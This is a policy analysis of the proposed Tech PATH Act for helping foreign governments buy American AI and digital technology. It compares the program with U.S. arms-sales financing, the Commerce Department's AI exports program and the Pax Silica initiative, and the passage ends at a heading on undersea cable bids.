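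By early December the defense bill was moving again. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken a first procedural step toward a package combining the defense bill with a stopgap spending bill and other year-end priorities. Government funding was due to expire on December 11. Thune said the defense bill and the farm bill were both ready to pass if they had a vehicle "to ride on," and that negotiators might release the text that weekend. He didn't name any State Department bills in those remarks. The package is probably the Tech PATH Act's last realistic chance in this Congress.

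Inclusion would make the program law but probably wouldn't fund it right away. A stopgap bill generally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level and bars them from starting new programs, so the State Department would probably have to wait for a full-year bill. The House passed its version of the 2027 State Department bill in the summer, but the Senate committee released its own only in November, and the two chambers would still have to agree on one text. If the program's first money came in fiscal 2028, only four of the six authorized years would be left, for a total of about $333 million at about $83 million a year.

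The mood in the Senate may not help a program that would send business to American chip companies by subsidizing foreign governments' purchases. Nvidia would be an obvious beneficiary. On the day Thune made his move, senators from both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Banking Committee hearing on national security risks, according to Rosenberg and Rainey. Supporters can answer that the bill's security checks are stricter than those on an ordinary sale, but they would rather not make that argument in the last week of a session.

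If the package leaves the bill out and no other bill includes it, S. 4570 will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A senator could reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it would need another committee vote and new funding dates. It would also need a new Democratic lead, because Shaheen chose not to run for reelection in 2026. Democrats will control the new House, which needn't hurt a bill written by a Democrat and a Republican. But the new Congress will have its own priorities, and supporters would first have to find a House sponsor.

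## The arms-sales system the bill is compared with

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee release, Shaheen and Ricketts compare their bill to the programs that help foreign governments buy American weapons. MeriTalk reported that the bill follows the defense programs only "in part." It leaves out a major feature of the main arms program, Foreign Military Sales, in which the U.S. government buys the weapons and resells them to the customer.

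Under Foreign Military Sales, foreign governments buy American weapons through the Pentagon. Under Foreign Military Financing, the United States gives or lends some governments money to buy American weapons. In a direct commercial sale, a foreign government signs a contract with an American manufacturer without going through the Pentagon.

### From request to delivery

The State Department decides whether a sale fits American policy, and the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs the program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025), a government usually begins by talking to American military staff at the embassy. The staff help it work out what it needs, whether it is eligible, how it could pay, and what training and upkeep the weapon will require.

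The foreign government then sends a letter of request to the part of the Pentagon that handles the weapon, such as the Air Force for a fighter jet. Officials there draw up a price, a schedule and a payment plan, while others consider whether the United States can safely share the technology. Congress also reviews large sales, usually for 30 days, or 15 for close partners such as Australia, Israel and Japan. It can pass legislation to stop a sale, and the Pentagon can't make its formal offer until the review period ends.

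The offer becomes an agreement between the two governments once the buyer signs it and pays a deposit. The Pentagon then takes the weapons from its own stocks or signs a separate contract with a manufacturer. It arranges shipping and training, often for years, and closes the case when it has delivered everything and settled the accounts. American officials continue to check how the buyer uses and stores the weapons, and they count the most sensitive items by serial number every year.

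Each sale carries an administrative surcharge, and these fees have at times brought in far more than the program spent. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Ballooning Foreign Military Sales Admin Costs*, the balance of the program's administrative account grew from $391 million in fiscal 2007 to $4.1 billion in fiscal 2017, which GAO attributed to weak management controls.

### Who pays for the weapons

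Sales and aid through this system came to $104.4 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $117.9 billion the year before. Foreign governments paid for $75.9 billion (73 percent) of the 2025 total themselves, according to Legis1, a news service that summarized a congressional report. GAO's *Security Cooperation Workforce* (2026) puts U.S.-funded arms sales through State Department programs at $17.9 billion. Most of the system's business therefore comes from customers who can pay, while the Tech PATH program would seek customers who might otherwise choose a cheaper Chinese offer.

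Foreign Military Financing is the closer comparison for the bill's $500 million. It has traditionally provided grants that recipients must spend on American weapons. The fiscal 2026 spending deal gave the program $6.2 billion, including $3.3 billion for Israel and $300 million for Taiwan (Defense Daily's *New Two-Bill Spending Deal Has $1 Billion Foreign Military Financing Boost*). Taiwan's share is more than three times the $83 million a year that the Tech PATH Act would authorize for all its buyers.

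The State Department asked for $5.25 billion in financing for fiscal 2027, plus authority for up to $16 billion in loans and $2 billion in loan guarantees, according to Breaking Defense's *House Foreign Affairs greenlights trio of arms sale bills, including Taiwan support* (2026). Poland and Romania have already taken such loans and must repay them with interest. In May the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved a bill to authorize the loans formally, and said its arms-sales bills would equip more allies without new foreign aid spending. That claim is fair for a borrower like Poland, but less convincing for the poorer governments that the Tech PATH program might lend to, because some of them could default.

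Direct commercial sales are larger than either. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) puts them at $226.8 billion for fiscal 2025, up 13 percent. That figure is the value of exports the State Department licensed, and some of those deals may never go through.

### Delays and staffing

Officials have been trying to speed up Foreign Military Sales since at least 2009, according to GAO's *Foreign Military Sales*. A Pentagon official called the department "overburdened" in 2024 and gave no example of a sale that the latest reforms had sped up (Defense News' *The US tried to fix its arcane foreign military sales system*). GAO concluded in a restricted June 2025 report that the Pentagon was missing its own timeliness goals. The State Department's top arms-sales official, Stanley Brown, told a House committee in 2026 that the system "has not always operated at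 the speed or scale required" (IANS's *US last year cleared $330 billion in arms sales*).

President Trump has signed two executive orders on the problem. The first, in April 2025, told officials to make sales faster and more transparent. Because of the second, Federal Register's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon now publishes figures on how it handles requests. These are the results for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, from DSCA's *FMS Metrics*:

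| Quarter | Complete requests received | Offers made | Median processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 482 | 907 | 62 days |
| Second | 801 | 894 | 63 days |
| Third | 1,697 | 965 | 56 days |

Two months is quicker than the program's reputation suggests, but it doesn't include the time to build and deliver a weapon. The wait for an offer may also get longer. Requests more than doubled in the third quarter while offers barely rose, so hundreds of requests were probably still waiting for an offer when the quarter ended.

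Reviews of sensitive technology can cause some of the longest waits before an offer. They cover about 7,000 cases a year, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). One official estimated that more than 70 percent continue earlier sales, such as updates to equipment the buyer already has, and these pass easily. For the rest, officials may have to write a new policy or get several committees to agree. Finding out whether a precedent exists can take a few days to a year, although officials said delays at this point affect fewer than one request in ten.

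A staff shortage makes this worse. The Navy estimated that it was short 126 full-time employees for these reviews, and six of the ten defense organizations that the Pentagon surveyed had missed review deadlines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials finished some year-long reviews within weeks by working overtime and putting off other countries' requests.

In an August report, GAO counted 19,379 positions in this field across the Pentagon, about 1,320 of them in offices at embassies and other overseas missions. The government-wide hiring freeze of January 2025 slowed recruitment. In April 2026, six of the ten positions on a team responsible for improving the workforce were still empty. Even so, by May the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned changes to technology reviews and 46 of 66 workforce requirements set by Congress.

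The Tech PATH office would be badly understaffed by the Pentagon's standard. The arms system has about one position for every $5.4 million in yearly sales and aid. At that rate, a program supporting eight $40 million technology purchases a year would need about 60 people. The bill's $2 million over three fiscal years would pay for only a handful. The comparison is rough. Many of the Pentagon's people also plan military training and other cooperation, but a small office can't spread its lawyers and accountants over thousands of cases as the Pentagon can.

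### Taiwan's F-16s

The United States agreed in 2019 to sell Taiwan 66 new F-16 fighter jets for $8 billion. Taiwan expected the first two in late 2023, but by May 2023 their delivery had slipped to the third quarter of 2024. Taiwan News reported that the U.S. Air Force blamed technical problems for the delay, which had earlier been attributed to suppliers' troubles during the pandemic. Taiwan's defense ministry later said the problems were in developing and integrating software for equipment that Taiwan wanted in the jets. The ministry said these problems were solved and all the jets should arrive before the contract's December 2026 deadline (Taipei Times, 2024).

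Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, held a handover ceremony for the first jet in South Carolina in March 2025 (Shephard Media's *Taiwan receives first F-16 Block 70/72 aircraft*), but the jet did not reach Taiwan that year. Taiwan's air force eventually conceded that it would not have all 66 jets by the end of 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan will not receive all 66 F-16V jets by end of 2026*). In August 2026, two jets reached Guam, where bad weather and possible mechanical trouble delayed them (Taiwan Security Monitor's *Jets and Munitions Begin Delivery*).

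The first two jets landed in Taiwan in early October, almost seven years after the sale, according to *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026). The other 64 had not yet arrived, with less than three months left before the deadline. The jets may also come without their electronic warfare systems because of delays, according to reports that O'Connor (2026) noted in *A Quiet Month*. In July, O'Connor valued all the American arms Taiwan was waiting for at $29.72 billion.

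Taiwan itself causes some of the delays in its arms purchases. In March 2026, its legislature failed to agree on a special budget for American arms, which held up other sales worth more than $10 billion, according to O'Connor, Gomez and colleagues in *Abrams and ALTIUS Delivered, But Further Delays Emerge*.

Taiwan would probably have had the same software trouble if it had bought the jets directly from Lockheed Martin, because the engineers would have had to do the same work. A ministry buying cloud computing doesn't have to wait for a factory, so paperwork would make up much more of its wait. But if it wanted something unusual, such as an American records system adapted to work with an old Huawei network, it could run into similar software trouble, which a faster approval process would do little to fix.

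### Who does the buying

The Tech PATH Act (S. 4570) would not let the State Department act as a foreign government's purchasing agent. The bill's stated purpose is to help with "foreign government partner procurement," so the partner is the buyer. The Arms Export Control Act authorizes the U.S. government to procure weapons for foreign customers who pay cash, but the Tech PATH Act has no equivalent provision. It also doesn't create an account to hold a buyer's payments or a fee to cover contracting costs. Section 8 bars the department from trying to replace market competition among American suppliers.

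The department could probably still buy some equipment with its own appropriation and donate it. The bill allows "assistance" to foreign agencies without limiting it to cash, and the committee version refers to "designing and implementing procurement." That language would cover a gift of firewalls, but not taking $30 million from a health ministry and signing a cloud contract on its behalf.

| Feature | Foreign Military Sales | Tech PATH program |
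|---|---|---|
| Who signs the contract with the supplier | The U.S. government | The foreign government |
| Main source of money | The buyer, with American grants or loans for some | The buyer, with help from the program |
| Fee to the U.S. government | A surcharge on every sale | None in the bill |
| Notice to Congress | Usually 30 days, for large sales | 15 days before committing program money |
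| Planning and training | Available with the sale | Available through the program |
| Long-term maintenance | Often part of the sale | Possible, but not among the listed services |
| Favored buyers | Those that invest in their own defense | Those at risk of adopting Chinese technology |

The sponsors have borrowed the advice and financing from the arms-sales system but left out the purchasing. This makes the program simpler to run, since the department wouldn't need thousands of contracting staff or have to answer for a supplier's failure. It also leaves the ministry in charge of its own system. But the ministry itself would have to negotiate with a very large technology company and pursue that company if the product didn't work.

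The bill also doesn't provide for joint purchasing, which can lower prices in arms sales. When a foreign military wants the same munitions as the Pentagon, it can add its order to the Pentagon's, and the larger order lowers the price for both. The U.S. government also buys a great deal of cloud computing and software. If Congress let small countries join some of those contracts, where the companies agreed, this might save those countries more money than a feasibility study would.

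A Tech PATH grant would work most like Foreign Military Financing that a government spends on a direct commercial sale. In May 2026, a bill to open that arrangement to every country failed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee on a 23 to 23 tie. The sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, argued that it would get equipment to partners such as Ukraine and Taiwan faster. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the money would be more vulnerable to corruption without the oversight that comes with Foreign Military Sales. Democrats also said that companies linked to the president's family could profit, according to Breaking Defense.

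Meeks's argument also applies to the Tech PATH Act, because a ministry would spend American grants under its own purchasing rules. The sums are much smaller, though, and the annual report would have to name the companies that made the sales. Even so, the same House committee would probably handle the bill if the Senate passed it as a standalone measure, and supporters should expect the objection to come up. Requiring open bidding for every grant-funded purchase would be a good answer.

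### Products that change within months

An ordinary Foreign Military Sales agreement lists particular items and quantities. This suits a fighter jet, which an air force may fly for 30 years, but it would suit an AI model badly. If officials took 56 days to make an offer and the buying ministry took a few more months to get its budget approved, the supplier might have replaced the model before anyone signed.

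The arms system's blanket order, which militaries use for spare parts, repairs and minor services, is a better precedent. The two governments agree on categories and a spending limit, and the buyer orders what it needs over time. A technology agreement could similarly let a ministry spend, for example, up to $8 million a year on cloud computing and AI models from approved suppliers, and switch to a newer model without a new agreement. The bill leaves room for this because it covers subscriptions and licenses and has the office's director approve partnerships instead of individual sales.

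The Pentagon also writes some policies before anyone asks to buy. These "anticipatory policies" set out the basic review for a particular technology and a group of likely customers, so officials don't have to start from nothing when a request comes in. The Tech PATH office could do the same for common products such as firewalls and office software. This would be harder for AI models because their abilities can change a lot between versions, but officials could approve a supplier's next model on condition that it passes certain security tests.

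The arms system's long-term support matters even more for subscription software than for weapons. A ministry that stops paying for cloud computing loses the service, perhaps within weeks, and may have to move its records in a hurry, whereas a country that has paid for a jet still owns it even if it can't afford many spare parts.

### Compared with buying direct

For a ministry that can pay, buying an American cloud service directly would usually be faster than going through the program's studies and checks. Direct arms sales need an export license from the State Department, and sometimes a notice to Congress, but most ordinary business software can be exported without individual approval. Buying directly is therefore likely to save more time with software than with weapons.

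Foreign governments buy arms through the U.S. government partly because some weapons, including the F-35 fighter and some missile interceptors, are sold no other way. In October 2025 the administration replaced the broad categories on its government-only list with a narrower set of specific weapons. Sales through the government fell by more than 11 percent in fiscal 2025 while direct sales by companies rose, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*. The drop came before the list changed, and one year of large, irregular contracts doesn't prove that buyers prefer direct sales. The Tech PATH program would have no exclusive products, so it would have to attract buyers with money and useful advice.

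A ministry that can't pay for the American product or write a sound contract can't get it next month by calling the company. Its alternative may be a Chinese supplier that offers a loan, equipment and engineers together. The program would need to beat that supplier's timetable, and Congress would need a way to tell whether it did. The Pentagon's quarterly figures are an easy model to copy. The office could publish how many requests it received, how many it approved and how long each stage took, including the time from signing a contract to switching the system on.

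## The two federal initiatives the bill would join

The Trump administration already has two initiatives that overlap with the Tech PATH Act. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program promotes ready-made packages of American AI to foreign buyers. The State Department's Pax Silica brings governments together to secure minerals, chips, energy and other things AI depends on. Neither has a fund like the one the bill would create to help a poor country's ministry pay for American technology. But the bill's new office would deal with many of the same companies, lenders and trade officers.

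### From the order to the first 33 groups

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American AI. The department announced the program on October 21, the deadline, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. A week later the department's trade-promotion arm, the International Trade Administration (2025), asked the public how it should invite and evaluate proposals. In March 2026 Under Secretary William Kimmitt announced the program's next phase, saying that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

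Companies could apply in groups called consortia from April 1 to June 30. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had said it intended to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete. On that schedule, it would have decided on most of those submitted near the deadline in September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16.

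By then the program had a new name, the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's new term for AI. Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, because several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Microsoft, IBM, the data company Snowflake and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks are among the lead companies.

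Almost 16 months passed between the order and the first approved packages, even though the president wanted the program and an existing agency ran it. The Tech PATH office would also have to recruit staff and wait for an appropriation, so its first grants could easily take longer.

### What a package must contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules. A "full-stack" package must cover all five layers of the AI stack in Trump's order, from chips to applications. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer, by value, must belong to the consortium. An "anchor member" leads the consortium and is responsible for it. The anchor must be an American company with no foreign parent and must have experience selling abroad.

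Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud, with its subsidiary Informatica managing the data. Customers would use AI agents built on models from Salesforce and other companies. A government that wanted a service for answering citizens' questions could buy most of what it needed from this one group.

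A government that only wanted better firewalls would have less use for it. Buyers can choose only some of the layers, but companies have to assemble all five to get onto the list. This favors large companies and those with many partners.

Commerce has a second route for narrower deals. The 33 approved groups are "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a package without a particular customer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, an "on-demand" consortium forms around one identified opportunity and needs to cover only the layers that the deal requires. Applications for this route opened on November 30. It is much closer to the Tech PATH Act's approach because it can start from what a customer wants. But companies still have to be the ones to apply, so a ministry with no interested American supplier couldn't use it.

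### Rules on foreign content

A package is presumed to have enough American hardware if American content makes up at least 51 percent of the hardware layer's value. That content is the value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. A package built around chips from Taiwanese factories may therefore have trouble reaching 51 percent, even if an American company designed the chips. If a package falls short, Commerce can still approve it or ask the group to change it.

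The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to a model, and no country of concern may have an ownership interest in it. An open-weight model from an allied country can still qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. Commerce says it will not approve any group that includes a Chinese open-weight model, no matter who runs the model.

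Commerce's rule is clearer than the Tech PATH Act, which leaves unclear whether an American product built on Alibaba's Qwen would count as trusted. The State Department could adopt that rule in its own guidelines. Some uncertainty would remain about American companies that heavily modify a Chinese model and call the result their own.

Consortia also can't have members, subcontractors or local partners from countries of concern. But for the hardware layer, the call separately requires them to disclose anything a company from those countries provides. This apparently allows some Chinese components, such as cooling equipment, if the consortium reports them. That is sensible, because nearly all data centers contain something made by a Chinese company.

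Foreign companies from friendly countries can join a consortium. In exceptional cases, one can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models, as a "National Champion Enterprise." It can do so only in a package for its own country, and only if Commerce finds that its participation serves the American national interest. A Korean company could supply the model for a package sold in South Korea, but not for one sold in Vietnam. The Tech PATH Act has no such limit, so the State Department could help Vietnam buy the Korean model if the model met the definition of trusted technology.

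### How Commerce chooses and what the winners get

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether each proposal serves the national interest, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The Secretary mainly considers whether the proposal follows the program's rules, advances the aims of Trump's order, protects national security and has good cybersecurity. Commerce doesn't score or rank the proposals, and it has set no limit on how many it will approve.

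Applicants must name at least one target country or region and the foreign competition there, but they don't need to have found a buyer. Their case is stronger in a market where American involvement could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. The Tech PATH Act would give priority to much the same markets, so the two programs could approach the same ministries, with Commerce selling a package and the State Department offering advice and money.

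An approved group goes on a "menu" that American commercial officers show to foreign governments and companies. It may also get:

- introductions to foreign officials and diplomatic support for a particular deal
- a place at government events
- faster review of its export licenses
- priority referrals to federal lenders

Commerce guarantees none of this support and can also give it to a competitor outside the program. Approval is valuable mainly as an endorsement and as priority in several queues, and that priority is worth less when 33 groups have it.

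License priority matters more in some countries than in others, and its value also depends on who owns the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November chip rule, an American cloud company building its own data center in Jakarta may need no license, so it would gain little from faster review. An Indonesian ministry that wanted to own the chips would gain more, and it is also more likely than the company to worry about who controls its computers.

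In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The list of winners partly supports this criticism. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so these companies have little need for an embassy's help in meeting buyers in London or Tokyo.

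The program could do more for a younger company such as Armada (2026), a San Francisco supplier of computing infrastructure that is also among the chosen leaders. It could also help Microsoft in a country where Huawei has close ties with the government. To tell whether the program made a difference, Commerce would have to record what the buyer planned to do before American officials arrived. The Tech PATH program would need the same record, which would matter more there because the program would give away money.

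### No sale yet

The program does not appear to have produced any sales so far. This is not a sign of failure, because the first groups had been on the menu for less than three weeks by early December, and government purchases of this size usually take months or years.

The largest recent deal came about separately, when Commerce agreed on November 23 to let Qatar receive up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centers in Qatar. According to the announcement, the deal follows an economic agreement that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025. The announcement doesn't mention the exports program.

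Qatar could negotiate directly because it has a lot of money and wants a lot of chips. It needed Washington's permission to buy them. Most of the governments that the Tech PATH Act is meant for could buy the products they want without much difficulty if they could afford them, but neither a chip deal nor a menu of products would give them the money.

### Credit from the Export-Import Bank

Federal credit is the exports program's best way to address a shortage of money. In his order, Trump told agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, to use their existing financing powers for the chosen packages, as far as the law allows.

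The bank can do this on a much larger scale than the Tech PATH program. In 2019, Congress capped the bank's total outstanding support at $135 billion and set a goal of reserving 20 percent for competing with China and for advanced industries, including AI. That 20 percent is $27 billion, or 54 times the bill's $500 million. The ratio overstates the bank's advantage, since the bank expects borrowers to repay and the bill could pay for grants. Much of the $27 billion could also go to other advanced industries, such as biotechnology and renewable energy.

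Approval by Commerce doesn't entitle a group or its customer to any of this credit. Each lender still applies its own rules, and the bank must have a reasonable assurance of repayment before it lends. Heavily indebted countries that need the help may therefore not qualify, while rich countries that can meet the condition may not need it.

The bank also normally expects a buyer to pay at least 15 percent of the price in advance. A Tech PATH grant could be very useful here. In the earlier example, a health ministry was choosing between a $30 million Chinese offer and a $40 million American one, and could borrow commercially at 9 percent. Suppose the Export-Import Bank lent it 85 percent of the American price, or $34 million, at 5 percent over five years:

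| How the ministry pays | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Chinese offer, all borrowed at 9 percent | $7.7 million |
| American offer, all borrowed at 9 percent | $10.3 million |
| American offer, bank loan plus $6 million borrowed at 9 percent | $9.4 million |
| American offer, bank loan plus a $6 million grant | $7.9 million |

If the grant covered the advance payment, the American offer would cost almost the same each year as the Chinese one. The Tech PATH program would spend $6 million instead of the $10 million needed to close the price gap with a grant alone. The bank would have to accept the grant as the ministry's advance payment, and it would add a default-risk fee, which could be large for a poor country.

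Export credit works better for servers or a subsea cable than for a cloud subscription, which leaves the lender with nothing to recover if payments stop. The 2019 law extended the bank's authority only through December 31, 2026, so lending to AI buyers after that depends on a further extension. The committee also dropped the bank from the agencies named in the Tech PATH Act, so the bill no longer points to the best combination of the two programs.

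### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its senior official for economic affairs. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first governments to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, took part in the first meeting as a guest.

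The signers agreed to reduce risky dependence on single suppliers and to look for joint projects in minerals, chipmaking, computing, transport and energy. They also agreed to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement that set aside no money, so members have to fund each project from their own budgets, development banks or private investors.

Its text does cover AI itself, since the signers undertook to build trusted data centers, networks, models and applications, but most of the practical effort has gone into supply. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The program could make servers cheaper or quicker to build, but it wouldn't help a ministry choose a cloud service, pay for it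 or train staff to use it.

Membership evidently doesn't prevent a country from using Chinese models, or Washington from treating it as a risky destination for American chips. Singapore's national AI program released its Qwen-based model a month before Singapore signed the declaration, and a year later the Commerce Department included Singapore in its new license requirement for advanced chips.

The Tech PATH Act is also not aimed at most of Pax Silica's members. Washington wants Japan and South Korea in Pax Silica because they make things the AI industry needs. The bill is for governments that might otherwise buy from China, many of which make no chips and have few of the important minerals. India is unusual in fitting both descriptions.

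Pax Silica could still help the bill's program find allied suppliers. The State Department would need a way to decide which "trusted foreign" companies can take part, and it could reasonably start with companies from member countries. But officials would have to check each company, because its country's membership doesn't show who owns it.

### Sellers' packages and buyers' requests

Unlike the exports program, which starts with what companies have to sell, the bill is meant to start with a problem a foreign government needs to solve.

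| | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica | Tech PATH program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Commerce | State | State |
| Starting point | A package assembled by companies | An agreement between governments | A government's request |
| Products | The full AI stack, or part of it for on-demand deals | Minerals, chips, energy and other supplies for AI | AI and other digital technology |
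| Customers | Foreign governments and companies | None directly | Foreign governments and international organizations |
| Money for buyers | Referrals to federal lenders | None in the declaration | $500 million, if Congress provides it |
| Legal basis | An executive order | A political declaration | An act of Congress, for eight years |

The difference could shrink in practice. The commercial officers who would help the State Department find buyers will also have a list of 33 packages to offer. An officer who hears that a ministry has trouble with its patient records will naturally think of a package already on the list, and the ministry may then request what the officer has just shown it. The best protection would be a feasibility study done before the sales presentation by someone with no stake in the sale.

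The two programs could also work well together, with Commerce contributing the suppliers and licenses, and State the study, the training and part of the price. Commerce has already checked 33 groups for foreign ownership and examined their security plans, and the Tech PATH office could use those results instead of repeating the checks. The office could invite several groups to bid for the same ministry's contract, which would put downward pressure on prices. If none of the packages suited the ministry, companies could form an on-demand consortium to meet its request.

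The clearest duplication is in the first contact with buyers. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the center as the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI, and the bill would open a second one. A small country's technology ministry, which may have only a few people who can handle foreign offers, would have to explain its needs twice, and perhaps a third time to a lender, unless the departments agreed on a single application.

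Their lists could also conflict. Commerce and the bill take their definitions of a country of concern from different laws, so a supplier could in principle qualify under one definition but not the other. Commerce also wants American content, while the bill would let State support an allied product. If a ministry asked for a Finnish network and a French model, State could reasonably help, and Commerce could reasonably object that federal money was going to competitors of the companies on its own list.

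No official below the president would clearly have the final say in such a dispute. Commerce decides which packages to promote and which chip exports to license. Under the bill, the director of the State Department's new office would approve the partnerships with governments. Federal support for Commerce's packages goes partly through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025). The Secretary of State chairs that group, and Trump's order also makes the Secretary responsible for a government-wide strategy on AI exports.

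State would therefore have more influence in disputes about money, and Commerce in disputes about licenses. Either department could stall a purchase that needed both money and a license, and the White House would have to settle a serious disagreement. The programs' different legal bases could also matter, because a new president could cancel the exports program in a day, while the Tech PATH program would stay in law until its eight years were up. If the exports program were canceled, State would still have buyers' requests but would lose the program's menu, which would bring the Tech PATH program closer to the bill's original idea.

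### The worry about depending on America

The bill and both initiatives are meant to increase foreign governments' reliance on American technology, which many of those governments were trying to reduce. Their worries are partly about access to data. In June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's approval. Under oath, Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

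The difficulty is that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in another country. Keeping data in Paris or Dakar therefore doesn't remove the risk if an American company runs the data center.

The bill's sponsors raise the same danger about Chinese suppliers. The two cases aren't equal, because an American company can fight an order in an independent court, which a Chinese company has little hope of doing. But a foreign government that already distrusts Washington may not find that difference reassuring enough, and French senators have raised the question even though France is an American ally.

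Governments also worry that the United States could cut off a service they use. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

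European governments have begun to act on these fears. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would start moving its staff from Microsoft Office to the free, open-source LibreOffice. In November, European Union governments backed a declaration on digital sovereignty at a summit in Berlin. The European Parliament adopted a resolution in January 2026 noting that the EU depends on other countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. That figure covers all foreign suppliers, not only American ones.

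Some technology buyers have similar plans. The research company Gartner surveyed 241 technology chiefs in Western Europe in 2025, and 61 percent expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. But moving a large organization off an American cloud service is expensive, so many of these customers will probably still be with Microsoft or Amazon in five years.

This evidence comes from rich countries that can afford to build or buy alternatives, so it is weaker evidence about the program's more likely customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Senegal replaced one kind of dependence with another when it chose Huawei for its national data center. A government in that position might be safest with two foreign suppliers, such as a Chinese network and an American cloud service, because neither country could then shut down everything, though this arrangement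 would satisfy the bill's sponsors less than it would the government.

American officials have made the worry harder to dismiss. Trump's order aims to have American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to "secure our continued technological dominance," as CyberScoop quotes it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's warning against relying on foreign AI was about Chinese models, but Indonesia or Brazil could apply it to American AI.

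In its November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy. There is a good case for punishing evasion, but the warning means a buyer country's access to American computing could depend on how Washington judges its conduct and that of its private data centers.

### The American reply

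The administration's main answer is that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made this argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and said that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for a country's own people. The argument is largely right economically. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories for its best chips, and a country that waited for a homegrown equivalent of every American product could wait for decades.

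A government that owns its servers may still fear being cut off, since it can still need American software updates and replacement chips. Ownership can also come with American oversight. Under the Qatar deal, QAI can own up to 100,000 chips, but Commerce will monitor who has physical and remote access to them, so Qatar won't be free to rent them to whomever it likes.

The "National Champion" rule is a more practical concession, because it lets a country's own company supply the main hardware or the model. This benefits governments with a strong technology industry, but not countries that have no such company. An American anchor must still lead the group.

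American companies have also made promises. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The promise to sue has some value because American courts are independent, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost. Other companies now sell independence as a product. Armada calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company," which would make little commercial sense if foreign customers weren't asking for independence.

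A ministry can protect itself through the details of its contract. It can hold the encryption keys for its stored records so that the cloud company can't read them, although an AI model still has to work on unencrypted text. It can require copies of its data in a format that another supplier can use. It can also choose an open-weight American model, which it could keep running on its own machines after a dispute. The Tech PATH Act is better suited to such terms than the Commerce Department's menu, because the ministry would write its own requirements and the State Department could pay for an adviser to help. But the State Department would have to be willing to fund arrangements that make it easier for the customer to leave.

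## Two earlier contests with Chinese suppliers

The U.S. government has used money and diplomacy against Chinese suppliers before. A Chinese company was about to get the contract to build SeaMeWe-6, an undersea internet cable between Singapore and France, but after a long American campaign, the New Jersey company SubCom won it in 2022. In 2021, a group that had been offered an American loan won a telecoms license in Ethiopia. Washington counted both as victories, but the cable still isn't in service, and the Ethiopian group never drew the loan and chose Huawei as its supplier for most of the country.

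### The bids for SeaMeWe-6

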